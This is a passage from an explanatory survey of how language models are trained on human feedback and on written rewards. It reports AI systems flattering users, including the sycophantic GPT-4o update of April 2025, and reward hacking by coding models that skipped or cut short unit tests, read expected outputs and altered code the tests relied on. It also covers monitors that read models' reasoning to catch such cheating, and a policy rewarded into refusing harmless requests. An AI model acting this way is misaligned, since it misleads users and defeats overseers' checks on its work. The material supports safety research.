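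Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions these features of the design. That is slightly unfair, since a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and a passage is not among them. But the same table lists no passage for the policy either, although the policy did receive part of one, so readers could hardly have worked out what had happened.

The study is therefore better evidence about evaluators than about RLHF. The evaluators had the full passage, yet they approved far more wrong answers from a policy trained to sound plausible. It is much less certain that a policy would learn to do this when it could earn the same reward by being right. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. The programming result has held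 up better so far, mainly because nobody has published a corrected version of it.

### Evidence, verdicts and practice

Evaluators who can't fully check an answer rely on cues, much as reward models do. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people judging language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Some of the shortcuts in reward models may therefore be accurate copies of shortcuts that evaluators took when labeling answers.

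Giving evaluators more time is the simplest remedy. It must help on QuALITY, where groups of people without a time limit supplied the official answers. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their study can't show how many false positives a longer one would prevent. Each label would also cost more.

A cheaper option is to have another language model help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Google DeepMind had paid raters check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An assistant model that searched the web judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was correct only 60.5 percent of the time, while the majority view of unassisted raters was correct 71.3 percent of the time.

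Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of the assistant's output. Search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences the assistant had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged incorrectly, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent without help, so the evidence did no harm. Other raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict. Their accuracy was 86 percent when the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A warning that the assistant might be mistaken did not prevent this.

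Total accuracy was 91.3 percent when raters with evidence judged the 280 uncertain sentences and the assistant judged the rest, compared with 89.3 percent when the raters had no help. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because the raters with evidence worked later and could have taken part before. In a still later round, unassisted raters brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 percent. By then, individual raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate.

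Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern on nine datasets, including QuALITY. They showed participants the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, with a short explanation of each. On questions where the model had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's 37.7 percent. Participants gained 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. They tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

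The same researchers also had the model split each question into smaller ones, answer those on which its confidence was high and pass the rest to people. This raised accuracy on the low-confidence QuALITY questions by 25 points, apparently the best result in the study. The gain came almost entirely from replacing human judgment with the model's, because the model passed only 0.5 percent of the QuALITY subtasks to people and put the final answer together itself. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. Accuracy did not improve on three tests of spotting deception, because the model's subtasks covered the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and not whether anyone in it was behaving suspiciously.

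### Critics and debates

A helper can also point out faults instead of giving an answer. OpenAI's CriticGPT does this, and Jain and colleagues describe its results as mixed. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters given a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant, in which case the raters add nothing.

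In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them, so each model has a reason to expose the other's errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), about half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the reported p-value for this increase is 1.0, so the data don't support the paper's claim that the benefit carried over. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Human judges reached 70.1 percent accuracy, and language models playing people with similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent.

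Even in the better of these human results, about 30 percent of judgments were wrong. Jain and colleagues also tried a single round of debate, but it neither helped nor hurt their raters, who may have ignored it. A debater can also win with an argument too complicated for the judge to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) discusses newer forms of debate designed to reduce this problem, and notes that one proposed safety case for debate training still depends on assumptions about such arguments.

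### Whether the error moves into the helper

Better evaluation removes labelling error when people learn to judge better or receive something they can check themselves. Practice removed error for Jain and colleagues' raters, and quoted evidence did so for a while. When a helper supplies a verdict instead, much of the error moves to the helper's judgement. Labels may still improve on average, because the helper is often more accurate than the person, but the helper's mistakes then affect them.

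This matters more once a policy trains on the labels. Jain and colleagues' assistant was wrong on 40 percent of the uncertain sentences, and at that rate showing its verdict did roughly as much harm as good. A policy that learned to produce sentences the assistant misjudges would raise that rate, and showing the verdicts would then make the labels worse than giving evaluators no help. Quoted evidence is safer because it did no measurable harm even when the assistant was wrong. But a policy might learn to choose claims for which a search turns up misleading evidence, much as Wen and colleagues' policy picked misleading fragments from real passages.

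An automatic detector may fail in the same way. Wen and colleagues tested one that reads a model's internal activations. It almost perfectly recognized flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs that had misled evaluators after RLHF.

Neither Jain and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues trained a policy on the assisted labels. They measured error rates on fixed sets of questions and sentences, which nobody had optimized to mislead an assisted evaluator. Xu and colleagues say it is still an open question when human input makes the labels more reliable under optimization pressure.

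## Flattery in preference data and in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Evaluators may also prefer a worse answer because it is pleasant to hear. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters its users, for example by agreeing with their mistaken opinions, praising weak work or giving up a correct answer as soon as someone objects. More time and better tools can help an evaluator find a hidden error, but they may not help against flattery, because the flattery may be what the evaluator likes about the answer.

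### Answers that match the user's views

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five tended to adjust their answers to suit the user. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. Developers have since replaced these models, but researchers still debate the paper's explanation that human judgments partly reward flattery.

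To test this explanation, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature influenced the choice if everything else was equal:

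$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $a$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer $b$ has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight of feature $i$ is $\alpha_i$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the hidden score replaced by a weighted sum of named features. It predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

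No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 percent. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They scored the answers with Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The comparison was uneven because the bare correction explained nothing, while the agreeable answer was the one a similar reward model had rated highest out of 4,096. Some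 of the 95 percent may reflect a preference for longer, more detailed answers. When the correction explained the user's mistake, it usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45 percent of the time.

Crowdworkers without internet access judged the same kind of pair, with five workers per pair. They also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers did not hold these misconceptions themselves, so a response that endorsed one did not flatter them. Their mistakes look more like failures to detect errors than a preference for agreement.

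Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat misattributions and to adjust its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

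A better comparison uses the same reward model but places a request for truthful answers before the conversation. Answers selected this way were consistently less sycophantic, so the ordinary reward model, without the request, missed some available truthfulness. The researchers also sampled 4,096 answers per misconception from a policy instructed to flatter. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the sample contained a truthful answer, but the reward model scored a flattering one higher.

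### A recheck of three datasets

An assistant should agree with a user who states a correct fact, so a dataset full of users who are right will show a preference for agreement that doesn't need fixing. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to separate this kind of agreement from flattery. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid, then rate each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the claim) to 6 (explicit validation). The model also flagged inappropriate agreement, where an answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. On 299 test items, the model matched the majority of three human labellers 92 percent of the time.

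The researchers graded samples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer dataset for which annotators in five countries chose among four answers. Each of those choices counts as three pairs in the table. A gap is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
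|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable (%) | 35.5 | 28.4 | 15.8 |
| Equally agreeable (%) | 39.6 | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Preferred answer less agreeable (%) | 24.9 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Gap, all pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid claim, user not open to disagreement | +19.3 | +21.8 | +8.6 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Only the preferred answer agrees inappropriately (%) | 8.8 | 10.9 | 6.6 |
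| Only the rejected answer agrees inappropriately (%) | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.5 |

Preferred answers were only somewhat more agreeable, ties were the most common result in every dataset, and many of the largest gaps occurred where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that people generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. Developers want to stop models from challenging valid claims, and preferred answers were also less likely to do this.

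In the newer study of HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time, excluding ties, which is close to the 56 percent estimated for the strongest features in the 2023 regression. The two studies differ more in their interpretation, because only the newer one checked whether the user was right.

The gaps for inappropriate agreement are small partly because the two answers did not differ in this respect in at least 80 percent of pairs. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, people chose it 58 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 percent in Chatbot Arena and 50 percent in Community Alignment. These are the pairs that would teach a reward model whether to penalize flattery, and in the first two datasets they would teach it to reward flattery. A preference of this size isn't necessarily harmless, since the WebGPT reward model learned a strong preference for length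 from labels that favored longer answers only slightly.

However, these answers may have won for other reasons, such as being more detailed. Unlike the 2023 regression, the newer comparison does not control for other features. Also, nobody trained a reward model on the labels to see what it would learn.

The differences between the datasets suggest that it matters who judges and what the developers ask of them. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, and its gap was largest on invalid claims about morals or other people, where users presumably cared about being right. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers who judged as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment was built to study differences in values, and its annotators hardly favored agreement. The datasets also contain different kinds of conversation, so the method of collection can't explain all the differences between them.

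### When users judge advice about themselves

The most direct evidence that people like flattery comes from experiments in which they judged advice about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues includes 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time, although the forum had ruled against the poster in every case.

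The published paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, and the preprint describes two of them in detail. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model either to approve or to disapprove of the user's actions. People who received approval rated the quality of the answers 9 percent higher, trusted the model more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 percent higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Both groups were about equally likely to describe the model as objective.

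These results may overstate the appeal of flattery. The alternative version of GPT-4o had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compared approval with condemnation. Many people might have rated a tactful, balanced answer as highly as the flattering one. The preprint's other experiment, in which participants read an answer to an invented dispute, also compared a verdict for the user with one against the user.

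Cheng and several of the same colleagues had looked for such preferences in existing data in an earlier paper, *ELEPHANT* (2025). Across 1,404 requests for personal advice from PRISM and two other datasets, the preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or suggest indirect action. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who count four datasets in this work rather than three, describe the differences as significant but small. A preference for warm wording is also less worrying than a preference for accepting false premises would be, because a warm answer can still correct the user.

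Results depend heavily on the definition of sycophancy. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which mostly measures agreement about facts, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT's measures of how a model treats the user.

### Flattery from other parts of training

Most sycophancy may not begin with preference labels. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, using the copies their developers had released after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before any preference training, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average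 of 4.2 percentage points.

This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause, but it doesn't rule out a role for human preferences. Language models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the example data, so that data may already reflect human preferences. The preference training used DPO and a similar method, neither of which uses reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected answers did.

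Flattery can also come from a reward that involves no human comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favored avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For each value, the researchers then trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with another language model as the judge, one using instructions that emphasized the value and the other using instructions that emphasized its opposite.

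Emphasizing each of the 20 values produced more inappropriate agreement, and the average difference grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is. It does show that a reasonable-sounding goal can turn into a reward for flattery when someone spells it out, and that optimization then amplifies the flattery.

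People comparing answers often prefer the one that agrees with the user, sometimes even when the user is wrong, but this preference is weak on average and nearly absent in some datasets. It seems strongest when people judge answers about themselves. Other labels in the same data reward truthfulness, so whether a deployed model flatters its users depends on how its developers combine these signals and how hard they optimize for the result.

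### What happened in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a short account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

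By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says it trains such updates by fine-tuning on ideal answers and then using reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model uses memory (information about a user from earlier conversations) and added fresher data.

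Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company adds that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. In the shorter post, OpenAI says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

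OpenAI describes the clicks somewhat differently in its two posts. In the first, they are part of how it normally teaches its models, and in the second, they are an additional reward signal in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way, but it doesn't explain the difference.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a poorer label than a comparison between answers. The user sees one answer, often without a franker one to compare it with, and chooses whether to rate it. The answer may also concern the user's own work, plans or quarrels, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A thumbs-down is still informative because, as OpenAI points out, it usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up may mean that the answer solved the problem or only that it was nice to read.

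### The weights are a written specification

Each reward signal may come from data, but people still have to decide which signals to include and how much weight to give each. These weights are like the intermediate rewards that Popov and colleagues chose by hand for the Lego task. Even if a program tunes the weights, someone has to choose the objective it tunes them for.

OpenAI has not given the weights in either post, but a made-up example shows how much a small change can matter. Suppose a policy starts out giving candid answers 90 percent of the time and flattering ones 10 percent. The primary signal scores flattering answers 0.2 below candid ones, and the click signal scores them 0.3 above. If the clicks have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering answers' lead in total reward is

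$$\Delta = 0.3\,w - 0.2\,(1-w) = 0.5\,w - 0.2$$

By the formula from the three-answer example, the ratio of flattering to candid answers after training is

$$\frac{\text{flattering}}{\text{candid}} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\; e^{\Delta/\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.02, this gives:

| Weight of the clicks | Lead of flattering answers | Share of flattering answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 10 |
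| 0.5 | +0.05 | 58 |
| 0.6 | +0.10 | 94 |

Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 only returns flattery to its level before reinforcement learning, which might not worry anyone. Raising it again to 0.5 makes most answers flattering. Two separate changes to the update, each shifting the balance by 0.05, would have the same effect as that second increase. This is one way that changes that looked fine individually could fail together.

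This can happen even if the click signal predicts clicks perfectly and the primary signal is exactly right about quality. More data would make both signals more precise without changing the ranking. The fault in the example is the weight, so this is the old kind of misspecification, made by the people who wrote the total reward. The clicks also add labelling error, because what people enjoy in the moment can differ from what they want from a chatbot over months.

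OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the reward signals were meant, in part, to encourage the model to follow it. The combined reward favored sycophancy anyway, so the fault was in the reward rather than the written goal.

This analysis depends on OpenAI's account, which outsiders can't check from either post. A proper test would train the same update with and without the click reward, then do the same for the memory and data changes. OpenAI reports no such comparison, and an outside researcher would need its models, data and weights to make one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a related experiment that shows the mechanism is plausible. Policies trained partly to collect hearts from users learned to say "bye" more often. There is also some outside evidence on memory. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of an invented user before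 a question written for that user, GPT-4o's rate of inappropriate agreement rose from about 28 to 46 percent. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Tests that shared the reward's bias

Most of OpenAI's checks on the update before release came out well. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. But none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mainly covered direct harm by malicious users.

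In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how much people use the model. The update had also trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so a good result was to be expected whether or not the answers had improved.

To see this more exactly, let $Q$ be the true quality of the answers, $F$ the amount of flattery and $c$ the extra credit that users give for flattery. A test based on users' reactions then changes by

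$$\Delta T = \Delta Q + c\,\Delta F$$

If quality falls by 0.1 while flattery rises by 0.5, and $c$ is 0.3, the test score goes up by 0.05. Enrolling more users would make this estimate more precise, but the launch would still look like an improvement. A test can catch this kind of failure only if it weights flattery less than the reward did, or measures flattery separately.

The preprint's results suggest that $c$ is above zero for all the measures in the A/B test. People rated flattering answers higher and said they were more likely to return to the model. In practice, these effects would appear as better preferences and more use. Usage can have the same bias as ratings, though it may look more objective.

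OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, came closest to noticing the problem. Some reported that the updated model's behavior felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable numbers and a vague objection from people whose judgment had played no part in the click reward. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

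OpenAI found the fault and withdrew the update within days of the launch, which partly supports the view that people can repair a learned reward. User feedback was among the signals it monitored that weekend, and a written complaint, unlike a click, can explain what is wrong with an answer. But OpenAI fixed the problem by returning to an older model, and only after it had released the faulty one to the public.

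### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to an earlier test phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

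Blocking a launch on qualitative evidence addresses the cause most directly, because it lets people overrule a metric that shares the reward's bias. Its value depends on whether OpenAI will do this when users like the new version. Sycophancy evaluations should catch sycophancy if it recurs, but OpenAI can't write a test for a different fault until someone has thought of it.

Other promises leave more of the problem in place. In the first post, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of or come to regret. It would help less if the company measured satisfaction by whether people come back, because participants said they were more likely to return to the flattering model. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using clicks as a reward.

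It also promised more personalization, including a choice of default personalities. Personalization would let people who dislike flattery avoid it, but may make it worse for others. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, adding a matching user profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers caution that their invented profiles probably exaggerate the effect, because real users reveal less about themselves, and less clearly.

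## The return to written rewards for mathematics and code

People may prefer an answer because it is pleasant to read, but style does not affect a program that checks the solution to an equation. In 2025, developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, returned to such programs for tasks whose answers can be checked this way. They could have used a learned reward instead, so their experience shows what happens when developers choose a written one.

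The Chinese AI company DeepSeek first trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic by reinforcement learning alone, without a reward model. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the company made this choice because "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

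The company kept learned rewards in the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, for general requests such as creative writing and role-play. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had trained on written rewards for 10,400 steps.

DeepSeek supports this with a graph in which the score from its helpfulness reward model keeps rising while the policy gets worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the reward model was scoring helpfulness, and the policy may have become both more helpful and worse at programming. The graph also doesn't compare a reward model with a written check on the same problems.

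### How the checks work

Each of DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions has a definite final answer, such as a number or an equation. The policy has to put its answer in a set place, for example inside a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

For code, the software runs the policy's program on a set of test inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Some tests also check that the program is fast enough. A set of tests can never cover every input, so passing them doesn't prove that a program is right. Suppose the task is to return the largest of three numbers, and the test inputs are (1, 2, 3) and (5, 1, 2). A program that returns the larger of the first and last numbers passes both tests, but for (1, 9, 2) it returns 2 instead of 9.

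Someone therefore has to choose good tests. The original tests for more than 7,600 contest problems weren't public, so DeepSeek had one of its earlier language models write programs to generate new ones. It threw out tests that correct human solutions failed and kept those that exposed faults in incorrect solutions. This filter is sensible, but it selects for mistakes that people have already made, and a policy may make different ones.

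DeepSeek also paid a format reward, with the same weight as the accuracy reward, for putting the reasoning between designated markers. It then compared the 16 answers that the policy wrote to each question. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, training makes the answer more or less likely in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers pass, and we ignore the format reward, each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +3.87. Training therefore reinforces rare successes on hard problems most strongly, whether the policy solved the problem or found a way around the check.

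DeepSeek penalized KL divergence with a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from its starting point. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, still rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek had taken its training problems from competitions held before 2023, so the policy had improved on new problems under heavy optimization.

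### Why a pass mark can withstand more pressure

In the three-answer example, the poor answers took over because the reward model scored them above the good ones. When a check gives only 1 or 0, nothing can score above a right answer. Suppose a share $c$ of a policy's answers to some problem is right, a share $e$ is wrong but passes anyway, and the rest fail. By the formula from that example, training multiplies both $c$ and $e$ by $\exp(1/\lambda)$, so the ratio between them never changes. As the pressure grows, the share of right answers rises steadily towards

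$$\frac{c}{c+e}$$

Errors in a pass-or-fail check do most of their damage on problems the policy can hardly solve. If 20 percent of its answers start out right and 1 percent are wrong but pass, strong optimization raises accuracy to 95 percent without any decline along the way. If 0.1 percent start out right and 1 percent are wrong but pass, accuracy rises only to 9 percent while the reward approaches its maximum.

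This argument treats each problem separately, but what a policy learns on one problem affects its attempts at others. Suppose honest attempts pass 60 percent of problems, while some exploit passes all of them. If the exploit initially appears in one attempt in a thousand, training at λ = 0.05 raises its share to about 75 percent. The average reward rises from 60 to 90 percent, but the share of problems the policy actually solves falls from 60 to 15 percent. Optimizing against a written check can therefore raise proxy reward while lowering true quality, as optimizing against a reward model can, if one exploit works on almost every problem.

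Mathematics offers few exploits like that because the checker compares one expression with another and the policy can't alter the checker. In coding tasks, the policy's program often runs on the same machine as the tests and may be able to alter them.

### Ways around the tests

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained its most advanced reasoning model at the time on coding tasks. For each task, the model had to add a feature to existing code so that all the unit tests passed. The model found two exploits that spread to nearly every training environment. One ended the run before all the tests had finished, and the other made the software skip tests. After the researchers fixed the bugs that allowed these exploits, the rate of exploitation dropped quickly.

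Other exploits worked only on particular problems. The model read expected results from the test files, recovered reference solutions that someone had forgotten to delete, and wrote placeholders where the tests checked little. OpenAI had already blocked changes to the test files, so in some cases the model altered other code that the tests depended on.

The researchers used GPT-4o to monitor training for cheating. When GPT-4o had access only to the model's actions and outputs, it caught 60 percent of the cases where the model used one of the two general exploits. When it also had access to the model's reasoning, it caught 95 percent, because the reasoning often contained the plan in plain words. These figures apply to two exploits that a simple text search could find afterwards. Nobody can calculate a detection rate for unnoticed exploits, although Baker and colleagues say they haven't found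 many that GPT-4o missed.

In a separate experiment, researchers measured how cheating develops. They gave a weaker model the ability to edit the tests, told it not to, and trained it to make the tests pass. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they restored the originals. The share of cheating solutions rose steadily during training. The researchers had left this exploit open on purpose, so the result shows how reinforcement learning increases the use of an easy exploit, but not how often ordinary training environments contain one.

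OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the company's more capable models have become better at exploiting flaws in their tasks and rewards. Gao and colleagues saw no sign that larger policies exploited a reward model sooner. The two findings are compatible, because those earlier policies could only write answers for a reward model to score, while a coding agent can search files and change its surroundings. But OpenAI's evidence on this point is anecdotal, and a controlled comparison of model sizes would be more convincing.

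The behaviour also occurs outside OpenAI and outside training. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models from several developers tried to raise their evaluation scores by changing the tests or scoring code, often successfully. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make cheating difficult.

To measure how much of a policy's success is real, researchers need a second, stricter check that is not used in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this design with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models for 500 steps on 1,461 hard programming problems, using a lenient check and a format reward, and used a strict check only to audit the results. For example, if 80 percent of programs passed the lenient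 check and 50 percent passed the strict one, at least 30 percent would have passed only because of the leniency. The strict check serves as the gold reward and, unlike a gold reward model, can run real code.

The models in that study received information about the testing software, either in their instructions or in documents used in earlier training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had introduced this approach in 2025. It makes exploits common enough to study but can't show how often a policy would find them without help.

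### Rewards for format and keywords

A format reward is the easiest written reward to satisfy, since it ignores the content of the answer. DeepSeek paired it with an accuracy reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a format reward alone to train a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts. The reward grew 4.7-fold, but accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. Rewards that also took the answer into account raised accuracy more than four times as much per unit of reward gained.

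A second task had the model look at a picture with a question and either answer or, if the request was risky, refuse. The simplest reward scored only that decision. Refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it cost 3, while answering a harmless request earned 1.5 points and refusing it cost 1.5. If $p$ is the chance that a request is risky, the expected rewards are

$$\text{refuse: } 3p - 1.5(1-p) = 4.5p - 1.5 \qquad\quad \text{answer: } 1.5 - 4.5p$$

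Refusing earns a higher reward when $p$ exceeds one third. In the training data, 234 of 649 requests were risky, or 36 percent, so a policy that ignored the pictures would do slightly better by refusing everything than by answering everything. The reward also fell by 0.01 points per word, which further favoured short refusals. A policy that told the two kinds of request apart perfectly would still score highest, at about 2 points on average. But refusing was safer for a policy that could not reliably tell them apart, and refusals became more common during training.

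Yao and colleagues deliberately made the reward lopsided. They then tried to improve it, first by adding points for words that also appear in a reference answer, much as ROUGE does, and then by adding points for naming objects in the picture and deducting points for unsupported words. They used a 235-billion-parameter language model to judge what share of the answers gamed the reward, for instance by refusing unnecessarily or giving a stock reply.

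| Policy size | Decision only (%) | With reference words (%) | With objects in the picture too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

The reference words helped at every size, but the reward for naming objects made gaming more common again. A policy could earn those points by listing the objects in the picture without using them to answer the question. Adding another written term to a reward can therefore give the policy something else to exploit, as Popov and colleagues found with the Lego brick.

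On the chart questions, the researchers used a language model to judge whether the answer was grounded in the picture, and the share of gamed answers fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. They conclude that evidence from pictures helps only if it is checked reliably. This is plausible, but the comparison changes both the task and the checker. The same language model also supplied the training reward and judged the results, so some of the small improvement may come from answers that suit this judge.

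### How written checks and reward models fail

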